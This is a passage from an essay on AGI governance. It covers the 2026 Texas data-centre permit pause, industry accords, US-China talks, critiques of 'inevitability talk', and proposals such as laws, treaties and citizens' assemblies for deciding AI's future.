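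Officials also did not fully enforce the order. In October campaigners noticed that an automated system was still approving construction permits for data centres. The state's environmental agency suspended those permits, switched the system off and made companies apply on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The system had kept running because nobody had stopped it, a pattern Winner would have recognised, but people could still turn it off once they noticed.

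On 3 November Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Later that month his office told the agency that grid officials had finished gathering information, and the agency began reviewing permits again. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Other builders were hurrying to get approval before Hinojosa takes office in January. The grid operator planned to present its full findings on 10 December, after reviews had resumed.

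The Texas pause on environmental permits for data centres lasted about two months. It was prompted by local costs, and companies could still build in other states. But Texas had welcomed data centres, and its voters chose the candidate who promised the longer pause, though the issue was one of several in that election. Opposition has spread beyond Texas. New York has banned new data centres above 50 megawatts for a year, and Amazon dropped plans for four in Northern Virginia after a public outcry. If enough places refuse data centres, they could slow AI development and make it more expensive, even if none of them is trying to prevent AGI.

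### Agreements between companies and between governments

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord covers most of the American field, which a pause by a single firm could not do. But it is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The controls and audits might catch a dangerous model before release, but they don't prohibit companies from building one.

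In September the United States and China also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times reported that, besides the channel for reporting incidents, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release.

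When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement limits how the two countries may use AI, but not how far they may develop it. It would also be hard to check, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

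The American government has been more willing to restrain China than itself. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

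## Does inevitability talk foreclose political choice?

Texans could vote for a candidate who promised a longer pause on data centres, but hardly anyone has had a similar vote on AGI. Several critics of the technology industry think this is partly because of how people talk about AGI. If everyone assumes that it is coming, no politician needs to offer voters a choice.

Critics say that inevitability talk, meaning public statements that a technology will arrive whatever people decide, forecloses political choice by removing options from political decision before anyone has considered them. A parliament would foreclose a ban on AGI if it never debated one because its members took AGI's arrival for granted, but not if it debated a ban and voted against it.

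### The critics' case

L. M. Sacasas, an American writer on technology and culture, named this habit in The Frailest Thing's *Borg Complex* (2013). The Borg are *Star Trek* aliens who absorb other species and tell their victims that resistance is futile. Sacasas thought that many technologists and pundits said or assumed the same about technology. His eight symptoms include using "Luddite" as a casual insult, mistaking caution for nostalgia and announcing a bleak future for anyone who refuses to adapt. Someone with a Borg Complex may be thrilled or furious about the future. Sacasas wrote that people typically use such talk to stop discussion, and he called it a "refusal of responsibility" because nobody can be blamed for something inevitable.

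James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, applies the charge to AGI in his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which executives repeat that AGI is coming, so investors fund it, researchers join the companies building it and governments put off regulating it. He thinks technology leaders who say nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us". Once the public accepts the claim, he argues, "we stop asking whether it should be built". He calls the result learned helplessness, a feeling that ordinary people can't shape technology and must leave it to engineers.

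Other critics focus on governments. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, says that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands". AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that examines how automated systems affect people, has published a more precise version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that people first suppose AGI might exist and then take it as given. They argue that this assumption then limits every other policy choice, when AGI should be "one policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided".

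*The inevitability fetish*, a post by the blogger jodi7768, separates three messages that people hear in the word "inevitable": you can't stop it, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build it as fast as you can. The last two don't follow from the first. The blogger points out that death is inevitable, and hardly anyone thinks we should therefore have more of it. The blogger also describes a circle in which AI companies need billions of dollars to build what they say is inevitable, and raise the money partly by saying so.

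None of these writers sets out the argument step by step, but it needs four claims:

1. Prominent speakers present AGI's arrival as settled.
2. Their audiences believe them.
3. People who believe it stop considering refusal.
4. Governments, companies and funders decide differently as a result.

The speakers' statements only partly support the claim about them. Few laboratory heads say outright that AGI will come whatever people do, though many of their metaphors suggest it. The other three claims are about the effect on listeners, and the critics offer little evidence for them.

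### What the public expects

Most Americans expect very capable AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, covered two kinds. Expert-level AI, which is close to what most people mean by AGI, would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental work.

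| | Expect people to develop it | Expect something to prevent it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Superhuman AI | 67% | 23% | 11% |

The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it had an interest in the results. The pollsters also told respondents that several large companies were working on these systems, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. That may have raised expectations. And although the survey's summary uses the phrase "perceived inevitability", the pollsters asked what would happen, not whether anyone could stop it. A respondent could expect superhuman AI and still think people were able to prevent it.

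It is also unclear how much of this expectation comes from executives' speeches. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, argues that artificial superintelligence isn't inevitable but finds it easy to see why people think it is, because in five years AI went from barely writing a sentence to committing cybercrime by itself. Anyone who has used a chatbot since 2022 has seen some of that progress. Public First, a polling company, found that 55 percent of Americans thought AI would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, down from 56 percent a year earlier, so another year of confident predictions had apparently not changed many minds.

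In the same poll, 44 percent said they hadn't known that the leading laboratories were trying to create superintelligence. These people can't have resigned themselves to a project they had never heard of. They also lack the option of refusing it, but the cause is ignorance, which more talk about AGI might reduce.

Audiences also do not accept whatever well-known speakers say. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans about statements by public figures, 54 percent agreed with Sam Altman that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did, but only 22 percent agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die.

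### Whether belief leads to resignation

The Bryson Gillette survey suggests that believing AGI will arrive does not make people give up on limiting it. Nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. Since 67 percent expected superhuman AI, at least three in ten adults must have both expected it and wanted a pause.

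The pollsters scored respondents on how much they knew about what current AI can do. Among high scorers, 77 percent expected superhuman AI, compared with 54 percent of low scorers. High scorers were also more worried about the risks and more supportive of strict regulation. But an immediate pause was among the three most popular policies for low scorers and not for high scorers, who preferred to regulate AI like medicines. Perhaps people who are more convinced that superhuman AI is coming turn from stopping it to controlling it, roughly as the critics would predict. But the two groups also differ in age, income and education, and low scorers were more open than most people to having no restrictions at all.

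A harder problem is that polls like this one don't measure what people think they can get, which is what learned helplessness concerns. Someone may tell a pollster that he'd like a pause but never mention it to his representative because he assumes it won't happen. A pollster would have to ask him whether a ban could work and whether people like him could bring one about to detect that assumption.

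Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people start to like things they expect to happen. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Aaron Kay, María Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 people shortly before the American presidential election of 2000. They gave different people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win, then asked how desirable each result would be. The more likely a candidate's victory seemed, the more desirable people rated it, even if they supported his opponent. A second study, in which 203 students considered a change in tuition fees, had a similar result. People adjusted their opinions only when the outcome mattered to them.

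In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, compared people's attitudes just before and just after real, expected changes took effect. San Franciscans thought better of a ban on plastic water bottles once it had begun. Americans thought better of Donald Trump's presidency in the days after his 2017 inauguration than in the days before. Before an Ontario law banned smoking in places such as restaurant patios, smokers estimated that they did about 15 percent of their smoking there. Afterwards they recalled having done only about 8 percent there, which made the loss seem smaller.

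These studies partly support the critics, because they show that expecting something can make people object to it less. But everybody in Laurin's studies already knew the change was coming, and their attitudes still shifted when it arrived. If AGI is similar, much of the acceptance would come after it was built, and public contentment with AGI at that point wouldn't be good evidence that people would have chosen it beforehand.

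Another experiment suggests that inevitability talk can backfire. In 2012 Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told participants about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. People who read that the change was definitely coming supported it more than a comparison group did, while those who read that it was very likely, but that legislators might still vote it down, supported it less. Most people probably hear about AGI in this second way, as something very likely that somebody might still prevent. If so, telling them that it is coming could make them angrier. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a graduation audience booed the property executive Gloria Caulfield when she called AI "the next Industrial Revolution".

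The evidence on speed limits and water bottles concerns much smaller matters than AGI, and some well-known effects in social psychology have turned out smaller when other researchers repeated the studies. The argument needs a direct test, but researchers do not appear to have run an experiment in which they tell some people, chosen at random, that AGI is inevitable and then measure whether those people still consider refusing it.

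Some studies come close to testing whether inevitability talk forecloses political choice. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three experiments in which 7,867 American adults read short messages about AI before answering questions. The experiments measured collective efficacy, the belief that people can achieve something together, which is the measure critics of inevitability talk need. But all the messages were about what AI is and how it can be biased, not inevitability. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), a study of how wording and pictures affect opinion, measured support for banning AI, which the critics also need. Researchers could fairly cheaply run an experiment that combines the two measures with a message about inevitability.

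### How an expectation becomes a requirement

Inevitability talk could affect decisions even if the public ignored it, because a much smaller group of people decides on budgets. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars who study how technologies develop, described in the 1990s how expectations come to bind such people. Researchers who want money promise that their work could lead to something important. If enough others repeat the promise, it becomes part of a shared plan, and people feel obliged to achieve what was first described only as possible. Funders then ask applicants how their work contributes to the plan, and a firm with doubts has to explain why it is staying out.

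Their examples include membrane technology in the Netherlands. Scientists were making thin filters for purposes as different as removing salt from seawater and cleaning kidney patients' blood. Once officials and companies took up the idea of a single promising field and money was available for it, scientists had a reason to call their work membrane technology. The field became real partly because people had talked about it as though it already existed.

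The same thing seems to be happening with AGI. O'Sullivan says that researchers who might have worked on AI that can explain its answers instead join laboratories that make large models larger. The blogger jodi7768 notes that schools and universities now say students must be "AI ready". Neither example requires anyone to think that AGI is strictly inevitable. A university president who thinks it is 60 percent likely, and sees other universities preparing, has enough reason to prepare.

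But these requirements can lapse. In the 1980s, the United States spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, its response to Japan's fifth-generation computer project. The AI Now Institute describes it as a failure even by the project's own standards, and the government stopped funding it when it didn't deliver.

Expectations of AGI can also lead governments to regulate. O'Sullivan complains that officials have been too interested in future systems, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order, whose strictest rules applied to very large models, and a British taskforce set up to study extreme risks. The AI Now Institute makes nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of AGI lets governments do nothing. Both could be right if officials acted on distant dangers and neglected present ones. In that case, talk of AGI changed what governments regulated, which is different from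 persuading them that they had no choice.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI that a United States Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The overwhelming majority of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Industry witnesses described AI as unavoidable, and the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, concluded that a pause wasn't going to happen.

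That looks like foreclosure, but Blumenthal had at least considered a pause, which thousands of people had requested in an open letter that spring. He also had his own reason for rejecting it, since he thought foreign rivals wouldn't stop. He still wanted regulation, and later that year he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most advanced models. Leach shows who was at the hearings and what they said, but nobody can tell from this what Blumenthal would have concluded with different witnesses. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, likewise says that stories about AI affect its design, use and regulation, but he assumes this and doesn't test it.

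### Albert Speer's excuse

Inevitability talk can also serve speakers by making their own part in events look smaller. Langdon Winner gives the example of Albert Speer, whose memoirs partly blamed unleashed technology for the crimes of the Nazi regime. As armaments minister from 1942, Speer kept German factories running with the forced labour of millions of people, and the court at Nuremberg sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

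Speer made a similar argument at his trial. He told the judges that radio and loudspeakers had allowed one man to control eighty million people, and that telephones and teleprinters had carried orders straight to minor officials, who obeyed without question. Much of this is true, but it explains only how the orders travelled and doesn't excuse Speer, who was one of the people who sent them.

Speer also abandoned the theory when it didn't flatter him. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining factories and bridges, and Speer took credit for obstructing the order. By his own account, a minister could resist the machinery when he wanted to. He also publicly denied having heard Heinrich Himmler talk in 1943 about killing the Jews, but in a private letter of 1971, which came to light in 2007, he said he had been there.

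Speer's case shows how the excuse works, though developing AI is not comparable to what he did. He was near the top of a system but described it as something that had happened to him, and readers who felt powerless themselves found this easy to believe. The excuse only has to make the speaker seem less responsible, perhaps to himself as well, and can do so without persuading the public to give up.

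The grammar of inevitability talk can help foreclose political choice by leaving out the people who build the technology. "AGI is coming" makes the technology the actor and mentions no builders. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), a psychology experiment, studied sentences that also make an AI system the actor, as when Google says that its Gemini model can "understand" code. Such wording changed how much responsibility readers assigned to the AI and to its creators. However, the experiment covered descriptions of what a system does, not claims that a technology will arrive.

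If an AI company isn't to blame for the harm its models do because somebody else would have built them, then for the same reason it doesn't deserve credit for the diseases they help cure. AI companies are usually willing to take that credit, and a company that does so while rejecting the blame is using inevitability as an excuse.

### Alarm, truth and hype

A prediction that something terrible is coming can make people act. Campaigners against nuclear weapons relied on this in the early 1980s, and much public opinion in 2026 looks similar. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 percent said too slowly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent said "too fast" in May, when an Economist/YouGov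 poll asked a similar question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 83 percent of people who expected AI's effects to be very negative thought the government had done too little.

People who are alarmed about AI also tend to want limits on it, but that doesn't show that predictions of AGI cause the alarm. In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, and much of that opposition is about electricity bills and water, concerns people can have without ever thinking about superintelligence.

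In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people in all, and found that frightening messages, such as those used in health campaigns, changed attitudes and behaviour. The average effect was modest, about 0.29 of a standard deviation, and it was larger when the messages also told people that they could do something about the danger. The finding may not apply to AGI, because a person can decide alone to give up smoking, whereas stopping AGI would take millions of people and several governments. If it does apply, a warning about AGI should mobilise people most when the speaker also says that they can prevent it, which anyone who calls AGI inevitable denies.

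The critics also tend to ignore the possibility that the forecast is true. A surgeon who earns money from operations may still be right that you need one. O'Sullivan says the fundamental question is who benefits from making us believe AGI is coming, not whether it is. But if AGI is a few years away, a public that spent those years asking who benefits would lose its chance to decide. Sacasas is more careful, and says that diagnosing a Borg Complex doesn't by itself show the claim is wrong.

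Confident predictions about technology often fail. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sacasas cites the entrepreneur Phil Libin's "firm prediction" about Google Glass, spectacles with a small built-in screen. Libin said that in as little as three years it would seem barbaric to look at the world through ordinary glasses. Google stopped selling Glass to the public in 2015.

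But the sceptics' evidence can also go out of date. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the same researchers might answer differently now. The motives of the people predicting AGI are a reason to check the evidence about AI carefully, but whether AGI is near depends on that evidence.

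Calling AGI hype can discourage action too. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion responds to an earlier article there by Andrea Miotti, who had called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. The essay calls the fear of superintelligence a science fiction trope, denies that machines could improve themselves without limit and considers remedies like Miotti's unrealistic. It does want the government to test and approve the most powerful systems. But readers it convinces will see no reason to ban something they think is impossible. That removes refusing to build the technology from political debate as surely as the belief that AGI can't be stopped. No experiment has tested this effect either, so critics of AGI hype can't assume that being wrong would do no harm.

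Müller and Spielkamp face a milder version of the problem. They want people to treat AGI as an outcome that policy can promote or avoid, but they also want attention to stay on existing systems, and it is hard to decide to avoid AGI without discussing it.

This advice reflects a concern that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, such as biased software and the surveillance of warehouse workers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The concern seems to be wrong about the public, but it may still be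 right about legislatures, because politicians have less time than survey respondents.

### Laboratories and safety advocates

Several of the critics blame safety advocates as well as companies. The AI Now Institute says that warnings about human extinction make AI look all-powerful, encourage the idea of an arms race with China and reduce the debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. It also says that the people who warn most loudly about the danger have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That is an exaggeration, since investors and chip makers have done far more, but it is partly true. Altman gave the danger of AI as a reason for starting a laboratory, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for racing China depends on the belief that AGI would be decisive.

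The technology researcher danah boyd finds determinism in both optimistic and pessimistic claims about technology. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (boyd, 2024) defines determinism as the belief that if we do one thing, a particular result is inevitable. By this definition, "social media will destroy democracy" is as deterministic as "social media will connect the world". She thinks opponents of AI have taken to describing dark futures partly because damaging a company's reputation is the easiest way to restrain it. She dislikes the resulting frenzy but accepts that such descriptions can rouse people to prevent those futures.

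The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is plainly deterministic by boyd's definition, but its claim is conditional, and certainty that everyone would die is a strong reason not to build it. Müller and Spielkamp overlook this when they cite Yudkowsky's 2023 call in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large training runs as a pessimistic kind of determinism. Yudkowsky was treating superintelligence as an outcome that policy can avoid, which is how they recommend treating it.

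It is more useful to ask what each group treats as settled and what it leaves for others to decide.

| Who is speaking | What they treat as settled | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory heads who say that others will build AGI anyway | That AGI will arrive | Who builds it, how fast and how safely |
| Safety advocates who plan for arrival | That AGI will probably arrive soon | How to prepare and who should lead |
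| Safety advocates who want a ban | What superintelligence would do | Whether anyone builds it |
| Critics who call AGI hype | That AGI is not close | How to govern present systems |

The charge that inevitability talk forecloses political choice therefore fits the laboratory heads in the first row best. If Altman says that AGI is coming, he is partly announcing what his company intends to do, while an advocate with no laboratory is only guessing what people like him will do.

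The charge applies less well to advocates who plan for AGI's arrival. People can prepare for something while still trying to prevent it, as a town can build flood shelters while it campaigns for a dam. Some, such as Ryan Greenblatt, also plan for a world in which governments agree to slow AI. The risk is that funders and talented young researchers will all choose preparation because it seems realistic. Few people would then be left to argue for a ban, and politicians could reasonably conclude that nobody wanted one.

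Some safety advocates combine alarm with hopelessness, as Yudkowsky did in his 2022 post about dying with dignity. If warnings work best when people hear that they can do something, warnings without hope are likely to be the least effective. They treat both the arrival of superintelligence and its result as settled, which most laboratory heads do not.

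## Who should decide, and how

Even if people can refuse or delay AGI, somebody needs the authority to do it. In the last chapter of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner discusses how people might take charge of technology, beginning with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

### What Frankenstein did wrong

Winner points out that Shelley's novel has neither the assistant nor the stolen criminal's brain that the films use to explain the monster's rampage. Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, panics and runs out of the room. The next morning he leaves the house without making any arrangements for it. The creature, still harmless, learns to speak by listening to a family in a cottage. When it meets Victor again two years later, it argues that he owes it a place among human beings.

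Winner concludes that Victor's fault was abandoning what he had made. He thinks modern societies do the same when they put inventions into use without deciding how they should fit into people's lives. Part of a machine's appeal is that its users can forget how it works, and Winner calls technology a "license to forget". Victor first believes that his creature will be perfect and later that nobody can do anything about the disaster. Winner rejects both beliefs, but many people who call AGI inevitable hold something like the second.

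Safety-minded laboratories could easily accept this interpretation. Anthropic, with its constitution for Claude, has taken far more care than Victor did. But advice about looking after a creature doesn't help anyone decide whether to make it. Another episode in the novel is more relevant. Victor agrees to make the creature a female companion, then realises that she might refuse to honour a promise made before she existed, and that the pair might have children who threaten humanity, so he tears her to pieces. Whether or not he was right, he decided on everyone's behalf without asking anyone, both when he made the creature and when he destroyed its companion.

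### Technology as legislation

Most technology policy starts from the idea that technology needs laws. Experts predict the risks, economists put a price on them, and interest groups bargain over who pays. Winner thinks this overlooks how technology is itself a kind of legislation. If a town has motorways and no buses, its residents need cars almost as surely as if a law required them.

Langdon Winner argues that new technologies gradually form a constitution for society, which people adopt without debate, as if the American founders had slept through the constitutional convention of 1787. He calls this sleepwalking and distinguishes it from determinism because sleepwalkers can wake up.

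Winner also thinks that the decision whether to use a technology usually matters far more than the rules for using it. This is a serious criticism of the White House accord, which assumes that the companies will keep building more powerful systems.

The comparison with legislation is limited because legislators can read a bill before they vote on it, whereas nobody in 1900 could have listed what the car would require. A law is also easier to repeal than cars are to give up. A public decision about technology therefore has to be easier to revise than an ordinary law, and Winner's suggestions partly allow for this. He proposes that people who will live with a technology should help design it, that non-experts should be able to understand it, that it should be easy to change, and that people should prefer technologies that make them less dependent. Frontier AI falls far short of the second proposal,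 since even its own engineers understand it poorly.

Winner doubts that his own suggestions will achieve much, because existing technologies already take up the available space and money and there is no body of knowledge about how to build differently. He cites the counterculture of the 1960s, which led managers to wear bell-bottoms but changed fashions more than institutions.

He also expects little from teaching engineers ethics if they then work in organisations where responsible conduct is almost impossible. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described a similar problem. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece by the campaign group Eumans, Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he worried about the pressure of the race. Some of his colleagues feared it too but had come to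 accept it as a given.

### Learning by switching things off

Winner's most unusual proposal is "epistemological Luddism", or Luddism as a way of gaining knowledge. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Winner instead suggests that a group agree to do without a car, television or telephone for a while and study its own discomfort as evidence. A school or an office could disconnect part of its system to find out what that part was doing for people. Some experiments would only require people to stop repairing a system that was already failing.

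Italy carried out something like this by accident. At the end of March 2023, its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools for getting around such blocks. So either programmers didn't yet depend much on ChatGPT or they quickly found a way to keep using it, and the study can't fully separate these explanations.

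This method works best before people depend heavily on a technology. Switching off an AI system that a hospital needs could kill patients, and nobody can use the method to learn what depending on AGI is like until AGI exists. But a law firm could ask its trainees to work without AI for a month and see which skills they had failed to learn.

### Which kind of technology frontier AI is

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", Winner distinguishes two ways in which a technology can be political. In one, people settle a political question by choosing one design when others would have worked. For example, University of California researchers developed a tomato harvester that only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The researchers could have worked on something that suited small farmers, although nobody had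 plotted against them.

Other technologies, such as the atomic bomb with its chain of command, require or at least strongly favour a particular form of authority, whoever designs them. Friedrich Engels made a similar claim about cotton mills and railways in 1872, arguing that workers would have to obey the timetable even after a revolution. Winner thinks such claims need checking case by case, because people often say that a technology requires a hierarchy when the hierarchy only suits the people in charge.

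Frontier AI has features of both kinds. The rules about what a model will say or refuse to do are design choices that other people could make differently. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) says that small groups inside companies currently often write these rules in private. The need for enormous data centres favours large organisations, but a university consortium or an international agency could run them.

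The more dangerous a model is, the more its owners need to protect it like a nuclear weapon. If it can attack computer networks or help people make weapons, they need guards, vetted staff and secrecy. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models, the numbers that store what a model has learned. He wants Congress to make companies fix this before they train more powerful models. That seems sensible, but it would make AI laboratories more like weapons laboratories, which the public can't easily inspect.

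Even a technology that needs a chain of command doesn't determine who is at the top. Americans can vote out the president who controls their nuclear weapons, but they can't vote out the head of an AI laboratory. Winner also says that people decide whether to have a technology before they choose its features, and that they have the most freedom when it is new. A country that never builds AGI doesn't need a form of authority that can manage it.

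### Feenberg's case for democratic design

Andrew Feenberg, drawing on Lukács, sees machines and offices as partly shaped by capitalism, and he thinks the public should have much more influence over design. In *Democratic Rationalization*, he argues that the people who run technical systems have more power over daily life than governments do, so a democracy that stops at elections is incomplete.

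His argument depends on underdetermination, the claim that engineering requirements alone rarely determine a design. Usually several designs would work, and social groups choose between them. Early bicycles, for example, included a fast, unstable machine with a high front wheel for sportsmen and a slower, safer one for everyday transport. The two were rivals for years, though people now see the high wheel as a clumsy stage on the way to the modern bicycle.

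Feenberg also uses the British debate of 1844 over factory hours. Lord Ashley wanted to shorten the working day for women and young people. Sir James Graham, the home secretary, replied that this would be fatal in the "close race of competition" with foreign manufacturers. Parliament passed a ten-hour limit three years later, and British industry went on growing. Feenberg concludes that what employers had called a technical necessity was only one way of running a factory. He makes the change sound quicker than it was, since children worked part-time in British mills into the twentieth century. Britain was also far ahead of its competitors, and losing some trade to France is less frightening than losing a race to superintelligence. Still, opponents of the limit had confidently predicted that foreign competition would make it ruinous, and they were wrong.

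Steamboats are Feenberg's best example of a political decision becoming part of a machine. Their boilers often exploded. The city of Philadelphia consulted experts in 1816, but Congress didn't pass an effective safety law until 1852, and about 5,000 people died in the meantime. The law required thicker walls and safety valves, and accidents fell sharply. Feenberg calls social standards built into technology the "technical code". Once a code is in place, he says, people see a safety valve as part of a proper boiler rather than an expensive extra. If he is right, today's disputes over the cost of AI testing may look odd in thirty years.

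But engineers could study one burst boiler and improve the next. If the worst fears about superintelligence are correct, nobody will have 36 years or a second chance to get it right.

Feenberg doesn't think laws are enough, and wants people to use their own experience of a technology to change it. French telephone subscribers turned the Minitel, a terminal the telephone company had designed for looking up information, into a way of chatting and finding partners. AIDS patients, who were already organised through the gay rights movement, won wider access to experimental treatments.

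*What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?* objects that Feenberg has no way of telling which of these challenges advance democracy and which don't. This is a problem for AI, because people who strip the safety training out of a published model are also users altering a design for their own purposes, and some of them want help with crimes. Feenberg's examples show that the public can change technology, but he needs a further argument about when it should.

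### Who would choose

The main proposals of 2026 differ in whom they allow to make the decision.

| Proposal | Who sets the limits | Who checks | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside laboratories | The laboratories | Evaluators whom the laboratories admit | Read what they publish |
| State, federal or EU law | Elected legislators | Regulators and courts | Vote the legislators out |
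| Treaty | National governments | Inspectors, if governments accept them | Vote, where elections are free |
| Citizens' assembly | Randomly selected people, if governments take their advice | Whoever the governments appoint | Take part, if selected |

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who would have access like an employee's. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, say they think this is a useful start. But they object that the laboratories bring in the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so the results won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Nine of the twelve leading companies have set some threshold for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, according to the Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

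Laws give the decision to people voters can remove. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but each company writes its own framework. Neither law requires a company to get permission before training a more powerful model. The European rules also apply mainly to models offered in the European market, so they do much less to constrain a model that an American company uses only internally.

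November's elections gave Democrats at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. Even if all of them backed an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects smaller measures to pass sooner, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports. He cites a poll in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. He thinks a strong bill would still probably fail. If it does, the reason will be the number of votes the American system requires, since most voters don't think restraint is futile.

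An elected body can also keep the public out. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives spoke to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, say that neither the press nor the public could attend and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. They think the secrecy helped stall legislation because few people understood the proposals. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test, and Schumer blamed the Republicans for walking away.

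Treaty proposals would have governments make the decision together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's argument that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil should act with the EU, allowing AI companies into their combined markets only after independent audits and pre-release tests. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. Such measures would give a say to countries that can't build frontier models, although a company could still develop a dangerous system without selling it to them.

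Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected people who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. About 150 EU citizens from all 27 member states recently met three times in three months to discuss democracy, with AI among the topics. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission said these would inform its work, but it doesn't have to follow them. Ireland went further. After an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, the government put the question to a referendum, and voters agreed.

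Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* reports that Landemore has suggested using the companies' chatbots to consult far more people, since ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June. The companies would be running a consultation about their own future, so someone independent would have to write the questions and count the answers.

### A decision by a few executives

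Eumans complains that "a handful of companies and two governments" set almost all the terms for AI. If a few chief executives agreed to slow down, they would still be setting the terms. Patients who might have benefited from faster medical research would be among those who lose out, and nobody would have asked them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore notes that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future but don't include the public.

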